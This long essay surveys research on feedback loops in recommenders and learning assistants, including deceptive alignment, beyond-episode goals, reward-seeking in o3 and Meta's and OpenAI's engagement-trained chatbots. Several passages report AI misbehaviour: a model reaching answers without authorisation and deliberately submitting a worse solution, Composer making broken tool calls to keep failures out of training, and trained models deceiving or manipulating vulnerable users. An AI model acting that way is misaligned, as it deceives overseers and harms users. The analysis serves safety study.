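Google's advertising tests show that a company can select for changes in users if it sets out to. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes tests in which some people saw a different number or selection of search ads, typically for about three months. Afterwards, everyone saw the same ads again, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from a change in the people. To track the change during a test, the researchers compared the long-exposed group with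 people who got the treatment for only a day.

People became more willing to click on ads after seeing better ones and less willing after seeing worse ones. Google used these findings to build a measure for judging later experiments. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report benefited both users and the business.

Google meant to reward the later effect, so this wasn't a cross-episode objective in the sense used here. But it shows that launch decisions can favour a version because of how it changes people, and that the result can be good for them. It also shows that a short test offers limited protection, because once a company has a measure that predicts long-term behaviour, even a week-long test can select for changes that take months.

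### How strong is the pressure?

Without such a measure, a short test misses most slow effects. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a live test at Kuaishou in which the gains grew slowly until about day 80 and levelled off after day 100. By then, the new system had 0.2% more daily users than the old one, and 0.063% more people returned after seven days. Some of this growth probably came from the system still learning.

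A simple model shows how effect sizes and noise matter. Suppose a company tests several versions and launches the one with the highest measured engagement. Each version's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: the quality of its recommendations, its influence on users during the test, and noise. Their standard deviations across versions are a, b and e. On average, the winner's influence exceeds that of a typical version by

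k × b² / √(a² + b² + e²)

where k depends only on the number of versions and is about 1.9 for 20 of them. The same formula with a² on top gives the winner's advantage in quality.

If quality varies by 0.1% of time spent, influence in the first week by 0.02%, and noise by 0.05%, the best of 20 versions will be about 0.16% better in quality but only 0.007% higher in influence. If a longer test let influence vary by 0.1%, the company would select for influence and quality equally. Testing 1,000 versions instead of 20 would raise k only to about 3.2, so on these assumptions running longer tests matters more than testing more versions.

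These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured b on a real platform. If the model is right, a single launch exerts little pressure when users change slowly. But the pressure could add up over hundreds of launches if each new version inherits what made the last one win.

It is doubtful that later models inherit traits that gradient training can undo. A model that updates every minute goes through about 10,000 updates in a week-long test, and each one adjusts its parameters to improve its immediate predictions. In the unit tests, by contrast, PBT had the most effect when it acted every few steps. If a winning model has a tendency that reduces clicks now but increases them later, online learning will probably remove it gradually after the launch.

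Settings that gradient training doesn't adjust are more likely to last. These include the weights in a ranking formula, the amount of exploration and the definition of the reward. According to *Learned Ranking Function* (2024), YouTube chose training settings such as batch size by their effect on offline loss, but used live experiments to choose settings within the reward. An outer loop of this kind can change what the short-sighted training rewards, so it doesn't need to preserve a far-sighted set of parameters.

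### When software runs the outer loop

YouTube now has language models that propose and test such changes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe the task as a search for the best configuration Φ, which covers the model's design, its training method and its reward:

Φ* = the Φ with the highest M(θ*(Φ))

θ*(Φ) stands for the parameters that training produces under configuration Φ, and M for the live measures that the company ultimately cares about. Training fits θ to logged data using rewards from single sessions. M comes from real users over days or weeks, so it includes the model's effects on them during that time.

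One agent proposes changes and scores them on recorded data. It can also analyse user logs and rewrite the reward, for instance after finding that videos people share also get more watch time. A second agent decides each day which of these changes to test on live users and which tests to stop. YouTube has launched several of the system's changes.

Wang and colleagues want M to reflect long-term satisfaction, but a reward that makes people easier to satisfy could get the same M as one that helps them find better videos, which is the kind they want. The second agent must also respect limits, such as keeping some metric from rising by more than 1%, but these catch only side effects that the company already measures. Stopping unpromising tests early should at least work against strategies that lose engagement first and gain it back later.

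Other companies automate less of the process. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese games company NetEase that completed 1,586 evaluations of candidate changes to two recommendation feeds. The system scored the candidates offline, on data they couldn't influence. Engineers then chose which ones to test on users, and nine launches showed gains. Only candidates that reached live tests could have won by altering users' behaviour, so most of this selection didn't reward influence.

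Zhang and colleagues describe a problem with offline selection that they call the "KEEP ratchet". A candidate that wins by luck becomes the baseline for later experiments, and a series of such wins can look like steady progress. Some of the changes an outer loop accumulates may therefore be noise, with no effect on users.

*RecHarness* (2026) lists several more systems in which language models improve recommenders in a closed loop. At NetEase, a round of proposals and code costs three or four yuan in model fees, excluding training compute. Cheap proposals alone add little pressure to influence users, because that pressure comes from live tests, which still need people and time. The pressure grows when software also chooses the live tests and uses the results to rewrite the reward, as at YouTube.

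## Whether a capable model could aim at its own future training

Population-based training often produced learners that gave up immediate reward for a better position later, but those learners can't have planned it. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the whole policy was one number, the probability of cooperating, which can't encode a plan. A larger model might be able to plan. It could then influence its later training because it predicted a benefit, even if no outer loop had ever selected for that behaviour.

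### An objective that outlasts an update

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could happen. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for parameters that lower a loss. It may find a model that is itself an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer, and that model's objective may differ from the loss.

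Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It could have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its reward in training would be the same. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors. They studied this kind of ambiguity using more than 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how agents generalise.

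Hubinger and colleagues then consider a model whose objective covers what happens after its parameters change. An update might replace that objective, so the model has a reason to avoid triggering one. They illustrate this with an agent that runs for five episodes on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. If it goes to B in either of the first two episodes, an update makes it seek A from then on. After those two episodes, its parameters stay fixed.

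An agent that goes straight to B gets there once, while one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times. An agent that knows the schedule therefore does better by first behaving as its designers want. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Even an agent that can't tell which episode it is in would do best by choosing at random, going to B somewhat more than half the time.

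To reason this way, a model must have an objective that extends across updates, know something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would produce such an objective. They think it is most plausible when the task calls for one, for instance because actions have permanent consequences across episodes. A recommender's actions have lasting consequences because its record of each user carries over between sessions.

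### When the updates never stop

A recommender that learns online has no final update to wait for. If training corrected the agent on the grid after every episode, the agent would reach B only once no matter when it went there, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Continual training therefore removes the simplest reason to pretend, although Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model might still expect to escape modification in some other way.

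Continual training can also let a model influence its own training signal. On the grid, the reward for reaching A is fixed, but a feed learns from people's clicks and can change what they click on. Suppose the invented news feed had a lasting aim of getting people to read about sport. General readers click on 50% of sport articles and 60% of politics articles, so showing them sport instead of politics loses an average of 0.1 clicks per article. If months of seeing sport articles raised their click rate on them to 70%, ordinary training would favour sport too. The feed would have protected its aim by changing its readers, without hiding anything.

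A model that aimed at its own future training would have to keep that aim for months, since readers' tastes presumably change slowly. If it updates every minute, it goes through about 43,000 updates in a month. Whether the aim lasts depends heavily on how each update affects a goal that is not part of its training objective.

### How long is an episode?

A cross-episode objective concerns outcomes after the episode ends, so identifying one requires knowing where the episode ends. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months,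 because nothing that happens later can affect an update, and it may be much shorter. For a recommender that never stops training, this upper limit keeps rising.

Designers can easily confuse what they call an episode with the period over which training pressures a model to optimize. They may think of each click as an episode, but if the company also picks models by a week of user behaviour, that puts some pressure on models to optimize for the whole week. Carlsmith thinks outer loops of this kind may be much weaker than gradient descent, and recommends examining the details of a training process and running experiments before trusting that an episode ends where its designers say.

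Designers can also deliberately encourage a longer-term goal while using short episodes. A company might reward a model today for decisions that look likely to raise profits over several years. The model is updated before those profits arrive, so Carlsmith still counts the resulting goal as reaching beyond the episode, even though training favours it. A recommender rewarded now for a user's predicted return visits is in a similar position.

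### Would training produce such a goal?

Carlsmith's basic argument for expecting cross-episode objectives, which he calls beyond-episode goals, is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve each maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, without the time limit. Even if it does learn a limit, it may measure time in steps or words instead of calendar time, and the limit could then correspond to a much longer period once the model is in use.

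A model might also acquire a long-term goal by reflecting. Carlsmith imagines one that starts with a jumble of habits and impulses that favour collecting gold coins, and later concludes that it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have similarly adopted very long-term goals through moral philosophy. But Carlsmith doubts this is good evidence about AI, since many reflective people still choose to focus on the short term.

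His main argument against this is that training does not directly reward these goals and penalises them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing an appeal for the world to solve the problem within a century, it fails the task, and the update makes such appeals less likely. Designers can apply this pressure on purpose by offering the coin-collecting model more coins after the episode if it gives up coins now, and training it to refuse.

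This pressure works less well if a goal rarely reduces reward, because training often leaves small losses in reward uncorrected. It also works less well once a model understands how it is trained, because the model might refuse the trade to protect its long-term goal and so pass the test for the wrong reason. Carlsmith therefore sees most promise in applying the pressure before a model has that understanding.

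Training on click prediction can also fail to correct a model's aims, because it penalises wrong predictions, not lost clicks. A greedy model that aimed to keep politics out of the news feed could predict few clicks for political stories. The model would then never show them, so the log would contain no data showing that the predictions were too low, and training would not penalise them. Exploration would largely fix this, because it would show some political stories despite the low predictions.

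The absence of a penalty doesn't explain why a goal would appear. Carlsmith considers whether gradient descent could create one because the goal improves behaviour in training. If a model's curiosity sometimes distracts it from its task, training could weaken the curiosity, or make it long-term enough that the model does its task well in order to survive and satisfy its curiosity later.

This is difficult because gradient descent works in small steps, each of which has to improve the score. Making the model's curiosity slightly more patient doesn't improve the score if the model still can't expect to be free of training before that curiosity runs out. Carlsmith compares this to using only tiny changes to the connections in someone's brain to make them care about the distant future, when they mostly want to spend time with their family. He doubts that training would find a series of steps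 that works, but he doesn't rule it out, since gradient descent often succeeds where people would intuitively expect it to fail.

Carlsmith estimated a 25% chance that standard training on varied, long-horizon tasks would produce a model that performs well in substantial part to gain power for itself or other AIs later. That estimate applies to models somewhat better than humans that pursue goals coherently and understand their situation, so it has little bearing on today's ranking models. It also doesn't cover cross-episode objectives in general, since a model could optimize for next month's clicks without seeking power.

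### Do models aim at reward?

Researchers have begun to test the related question of whether models learn to aim at reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. A reward-seeking model is hard to spot because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

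To tell the difference, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
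|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader against users or developers more often as training went on, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. This suggests that reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, not just more responsive to the documents.

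The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward.

The o3 results concern reward within an episode. A model can break a promise in order to please its grader without considering later training. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seeking, in which approval is the goal, from instrumental reward-seeking, in which approval serves another purpose, such as avoiding modification. A model that seeks approval to avoid modification has an objective that extends beyond the current episode, but their method doesn't separate the two kinds of reward-seeking.

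A variant of the method might show whether a model is trying to protect itself from modification or cares only about its current score. Researchers could teach two copies of a model that the grader rewards finishing, but teach only one of them that the scores will affect later training. The copies should behave differently if the model is trying to protect itself, and alike if it cares only about its current score.

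Højmark and colleagues also mention a case that is harder to classify. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model may have done this to protect its score on that task or to avoid later consequences.

### How traits spread during training

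Some recent work asks which traits training makes more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, the replicator equation. In its simplest form,

dπ/dt = κηπĀ

where π is the share of a model's attempts that show some behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above average, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. Time is counted in batches of training data. If κη is 0.01 and a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts, 100 batches will raise its share to about 2.7% if it scores one standard deviation above average, and lower it to about 0.6% if it scores half a standard deviation below.

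The report's engineers fitted the constant on one run, then used the same reasoning to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

The equation expresses Carlsmith's central argument mathematically. Ā depends only on reward for the current attempts, so a cross-episode objective that doesn't affect them has an Ā of zero and doesn't spread. An objective that lowers reward declines. A behaviour that never occurs can't spread either, because π is zero. But an objective could still spread if it came with something useful. For example, if models that care about the distant future also planned better within an episode, training would favour both traits.

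Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader rewards can help in almost any environment, while a trick suited to one environment helps only there. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

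If this is right, click prediction is a single narrow task and so gives little advantage to reward-seeking. General agents, which are trained on many kinds of task, would be more likely to develop reward-seeking.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several aims that training could favour, though it stresses that none is certain to arise. For a recommender that has to win A/B tests, another aim might be to become the version that the company launches. This aim would extend over many clicks and updates. The model would also need information about launches, which the inputs to Monolith's click predictor, for instance, don't provide.

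### Goals that change after release

The experiments on o3 and Olmo used versions saved before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from a 2026 series of forum posts, addresses training after release. It considers language-model agents that keep learning as they work, either by updating their weights or by storing memories. Its claims are mostly arguments about future systems, not measurements.

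Developers can choose training tasks carefully before release, but afterwards an agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this to people whose employers reward them for engagement, who may drift towards content that grabs attention rather than content that is true or useful. An agent might also reflect on conflicts between its goals and replace them with a simpler, broader one. The new goal could persist if the agent had a lasting memory, but otherwise the agent would lose it at the end of the session.

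Agents that share memories or weight updates could also pass goals on to one another. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to give it to later agents. This spread needn't depend on reward. An agent could write a note for its successors while doing its assigned task well, so a penalty for lost reward might never apply.

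The post also argues that continual learning makes pre-release tests less reliable, because an agent with months of memories may behave differently from the version that developers tested. People can at least read an agent's text memories, but changes to weights are much harder to interpret. Recommenders that learn online have been updating their weights after release for years, and the checks that Meta describes look for bad predictions, not new aims.

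### Which systems meet the conditions?

A model would need three things to aim at its own later training: some information about its situation, a representation of how its outputs affect later updates, and an aim that lasts across those updates. The table gives a rough judgement for three kinds of system, based on how they work. No experiment described here tested a recommender for such an aim.

| System | Knowledge of its situation | Representation of later training | Lasting aim |
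|---|---|---|---|
| Click-prediction model | Very little | Probably none | Very unlikely |
| Recommender built on a language model | Possible if it learned from ordinary text | Possible, but rarely useful for picking an item | Unlikely on short tasks |
| General agent | Often substantial | Plausible, especially if it can read about its training | Unresolved |

A click-prediction model's inputs contain almost no information about how it is trained. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model can learn facts about its training objective because doing so improves its score. But information about next week's update doesn't help predict today's click, so ordinary training doesn't reward the model for representing it.

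Whether a recommender built on a language model could aim at its own future training depends largely on what the model learned from. OneRec and SONA learn from viewing and listening logs, which contain no explanation of how the system trains. A recommender that starts from a model trained on ordinary text may already contain descriptions of recommenders that retrain on clicks, but these would be of little use in choosing the next film. They could become more useful if engineers let the model reason at length before each recommendation or rewarded it based on a user's behaviour over months.

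General agents come closest to being able to aim at their own future training. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 explicitly reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. A model that can reason about a grader can probably also reason about the training updates that follow, if it has the relevant information. The tests don't show whether such a model also has an aim that would make those updates matter to it.

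The agents that tune YouTube's recommender are a special case because their job requires them to understand how it trains, and they can even rewrite its reward. If one of them had a lasting aim for what people watch, it could pursue that aim through the recommender's training, and updates to the recommender wouldn't remove the aim from the agent. There is no evidence that these agents have such an aim. If one did, its changes would have to pass YouTube's live tests, which they could do if they also raised the company's measures of satisfaction.

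## The same loop in assistants that learn from their users

A chat assistant trained on people's reactions can shape its own training data without aiming to, much as a feed does. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, suggest that the loop may be tighter in an assistant. A feed mostly chooses among items that other people made, while an assistant writes for one person and can rework an argument to meet an objection they just raised. The feedback also carries more information. Skipping a recipe video doesn't show why the person skipped it, but a user can tell an assistant that the recipe is too long and that they don't eat meat. The paper doesn't measure these effects, so this is still a hypothesis. Assistants and feeds both get reactions only to what they showed the user.

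### Conversation, memory and weights

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three ways an assistant can adapt. Suppose a user asks for shorter answers. Within the conversation, the request stays in the text the model reads before each reply, so the answers stay short until the conversation ends. An assistant with memory can also save a note and read it in later conversations. In both cases the weights stay the same, as they do when SONA responds to a listener's latest skips. The third way is to train on the exchange, which changes the weights and, if everyone uses the same model, the answers other people get.

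Memory alone can create a feedback loop, because a mistaken note influences later replies, which influence what the user says next. People can delete a note, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The same weights store the model's learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so further learning could erode it.

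Developers of large assistants have mostly changed the weights by retraining, with weeks or months between releases.

### Chatbots trained for engagement

Meta followed this pattern with the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, eight of which came after the public launch in July 2024. Annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the team trained a reward model on these judgments. The team also trained smaller models to predict how real users would react, and used two of these predictions to select training examples: whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and whether they would give a thumbs-up.

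Reinforcement learning then improved single replies to fixed conversation histories, so the training was myopic. The outer loop had a longer horizon because each new version went through a seven-day A/B test. The test measured breadth, how regularly people engaged at all, and depth, the amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

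Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, yet depth fell by 2.9%. On internal conversations, it rated the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

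Like Kuaishou with OneRec, they also found that it matters which version's conversations the model trains on. Training on conversations with the latest version led to 10.6% more depth than training on conversations with earlier versions. These conversations contain the model's own replies and users' responses to them, so each version helps produce the next version's training data.

Meta caught version 12 because engagement fell. A version that raised engagement by making people dependent on it would have passed the same test.

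### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that had passed its A/B tests. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

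According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

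An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 1 and a flattering one at 0.7, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply gets the higher total if user ratings have less than about 43% of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even though both signals still give the same scores.

OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it. By Sunday 27 April, early use and feedback had made the sycophancy clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

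OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and in the A/B test that evaluated it, so the test couldn't act as an independent check on the training. It is less certain how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish separate tests of each change.

OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people tire of, but optimizing over a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what satisfies them, as Carroll and colleagues showed in their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

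### A model that treats a few users differently

Five months before the GPT-4o update, a simulation had produced more extreme behaviour from the same kind of feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, trained it on which conversations those users rated especially well or badly, and repeated the cycle several times. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

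| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Hiding that the booking had failed | Lie about it, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
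| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers varied the share who did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave it only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions made these users sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that clue.

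This kind of targeting is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations involve such users, an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. The model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety data into the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix, though it did improve scores on those public tests. The second, using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model replaced false confirmations of failed bookings with subtler nudges to reconsider the trip, which the filtering model often failed to flag.

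The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers had designed them to, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. Every conversation also began from a description written in advance, so nothing the model did to one user carried over into later conversations. Most of the experiment is therefore about exploiting what people already want or can't see. Only the setting about harmful advice rewarded the model for changing what a user did.

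The models are now old, but later cases support parts of the result. The GPT-4o episode suggests that ratings from real people can push a much larger model towards agreeing with them. The problem of users who can't see a failure has also reappeared in newer experiments. Neither shows a deployed assistant singling out vulnerable people.

### Assistants that train on live use

Some assistants now update much faster than GPT-4o did. One is Tab, a model in the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that they deploy a version, record which suggestions people accept, and train the next version on those responses. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

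In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, people accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss.

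*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) extends the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In A/B tests, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

The model also learned two ways to game the signal. Composer calls tools to do things such as read files, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. This could happen without any plan by the model, because each failed honest attempt made such attempts less likely and everything else more likely, including broken calls, which never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by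 counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Tab's reward favors showing no suggestion only when the chance of success is below a set threshold. Composer's reward had no such threshold, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

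Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. That seems reasonable for code, which people can run, but someone who believes that a failed booking went through would have no reason to complain.

### Learning from what users write next

Ratings and accepted edits leave out most of what people tell an assistant. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the user's next message. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The researchers show the model the same question together with the complaint and compute how likely each word of its original reply would now be. The training signal for a word is

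A = ln(probability given the complaint / original probability)

If the probability of a word falls from 20% to 5%, A is about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. When the next message is unrelated to the reply, the probabilities hardly change, so training hardly changes the model.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved on every test, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems. The conversations were with older OpenAI models, so the experiment did not include the loop in which a model learns from reactions to its own replies.

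A second set of experiments did close the loop, using simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time by that user's standards. When the user's preference reversed, the model soon adapted. Such a model would adapt just as readily to someone who rewards misleading answers, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones.

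### When learning on the job makes a model worse

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied learning over many rounds. Each day, a very small model attempted 30 tasks in a simulated online shop, then trained overnight on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Its test score started at about 15 out of 100.

| Who chose the lessons | Score after 14 days | Later score |
|---|---|---|
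| The true outcome | 64 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 15, down from a peak of 52 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that read users' reactions | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three | Not continued |
| A stricter version of that reader | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one | 9 to 22 after 60 days in the four, still 0 in the fifth |

In the runs that collapsed, the model had learned from polite thanks that the reader misclassified as approval. The thanks came from simulated shoppers who had got nothing but warmly thanked the model for trying before they left. One to three such lessons on the first night were enough to ruin a run. The stricter reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, which kept most failures out but left only about two lessons a day. Those runs still got gradually worse, and Kongsilp doesn't know why.

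In a second benchmark, the model handled customer service for simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had really changed their booking. The reader understood their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of two models went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Nobody had designed the customers to reward lying, but they didn't know the outcome, so a more accurate reading of their reactions couldn't have revealed it.

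Even when its work was judged by the true outcome, that model fell to 13%. About three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. It got better at airline tasks and worse at the others, much like a feed that learns only about the topics it shows.

The models in these experiments are tiny, and in the shop they learned little beyond how to complete a purchase, so larger assistants may be less fragile. But a rise in the first week did not reliably predict how the second would go. In the year-long test, for example, the self-judging runs peaked around day six.

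### Testing a system that keeps changing

A safety test normally examines one fixed version of a model, and its result holds for as long as people use that version. If Composer changes every five hours, the version in use at the end of a two-week outside review could be 67 versions newer than the one reviewed.

In a January 2026 article, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave an example of what such a review could miss. Users sometimes object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason. An assistant that learns from their satisfaction will gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it, until the original test of its refusals no longer reflects how it behaves. The initiative judged continual learning at scale to be fairly far off for the most advanced models.

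Repeating the test on every version would measure the system's current behaviour but not predict how further use will change it. It would also miss most of the variation in assistants with memory, because each user's copy has a different history. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating trajectories, meaning how a system's abilities and tendencies change over time. Evaluators would put a system through long series of conversations with real or simulated users, let it learn as it would in use, and pause at intervals to test it. Many such runs would show which behaviours the system can develop and how often it develops them. The runs would also supply data for training monitors that forecast how a deployed copy will change.

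Two obstacles could defeat this. Tiny differences in early experience may grow until forecasts become useless, as they do in weather forecasting. A system may also have several stable end states, like the two-topic bandit that could settle on 98% sport or 98% politics. A test run that ends in a harmful state proves that such a state exists, but however many runs end harmlessly, real users may still lead the system to a harmful state. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how serious these problems are for today's assistants and want evaluators to find out, starting with assistants already in use.

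Their proposal tracks the system, but people change as well. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers should also measure users over time, such as their loneliness, dependence on the assistant and ability to work without it. The five controlled trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks. Composer could go through 400 versions in twelve weeks, so researchers testing an assistant that learns this quickly would have to record which version each person was talking to and how that person changed.

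## Ways to weaken the loop or the incentive

Of the remedies already discussed, inverse-propensity weighting corrects a biased log, regularised retraining stops predictions from growing without limit, and context swapping can hide an incentive from an outer loop. None of them measures whether a recommender has changed its users. Other remedies predict such changes and penalise them, remove the reward for causing them, alter what the system learns from, or give outsiders the power to check.

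### Penalising predicted shifts

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before launching it. Logs don't contain preferences, so the method has to infer them. A list of numbers u describes a user's tastes, another list x describes an item, and the item's value to the user is u·x. Under the assumed choice rule, people usually pick the item they value most but sometimes pick another. A neural network estimates a user's next tastes from their history, and is trained so that these estimates, combined with the choice rule, predict what people actually picked.

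To test a new policy, the designers start from a real user's history and let the policy recommend items. The network predicts the user's choice, adds it to the history and re-estimates the user's tastes. Many such runs show how the policy would change people's tastes before anyone has used it.

The designers must then decide which shifts to worry about. Carroll and colleagues don't try to list the bad ones. They pick two sets of tastes that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them. One is the user's initial tastes, u₀. The other, nₜ, is the tastes the user would have at time t after random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. The penalised objective is the average total of

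xₜ·uₜ + ν₁(xₜ·u₀) + ν₂(xₜ·nₜ)

where xₜ is the item the user picks at time t, uₜ is their tastes at that time, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. An item scores well only if the user's other possible selves would have liked it too.

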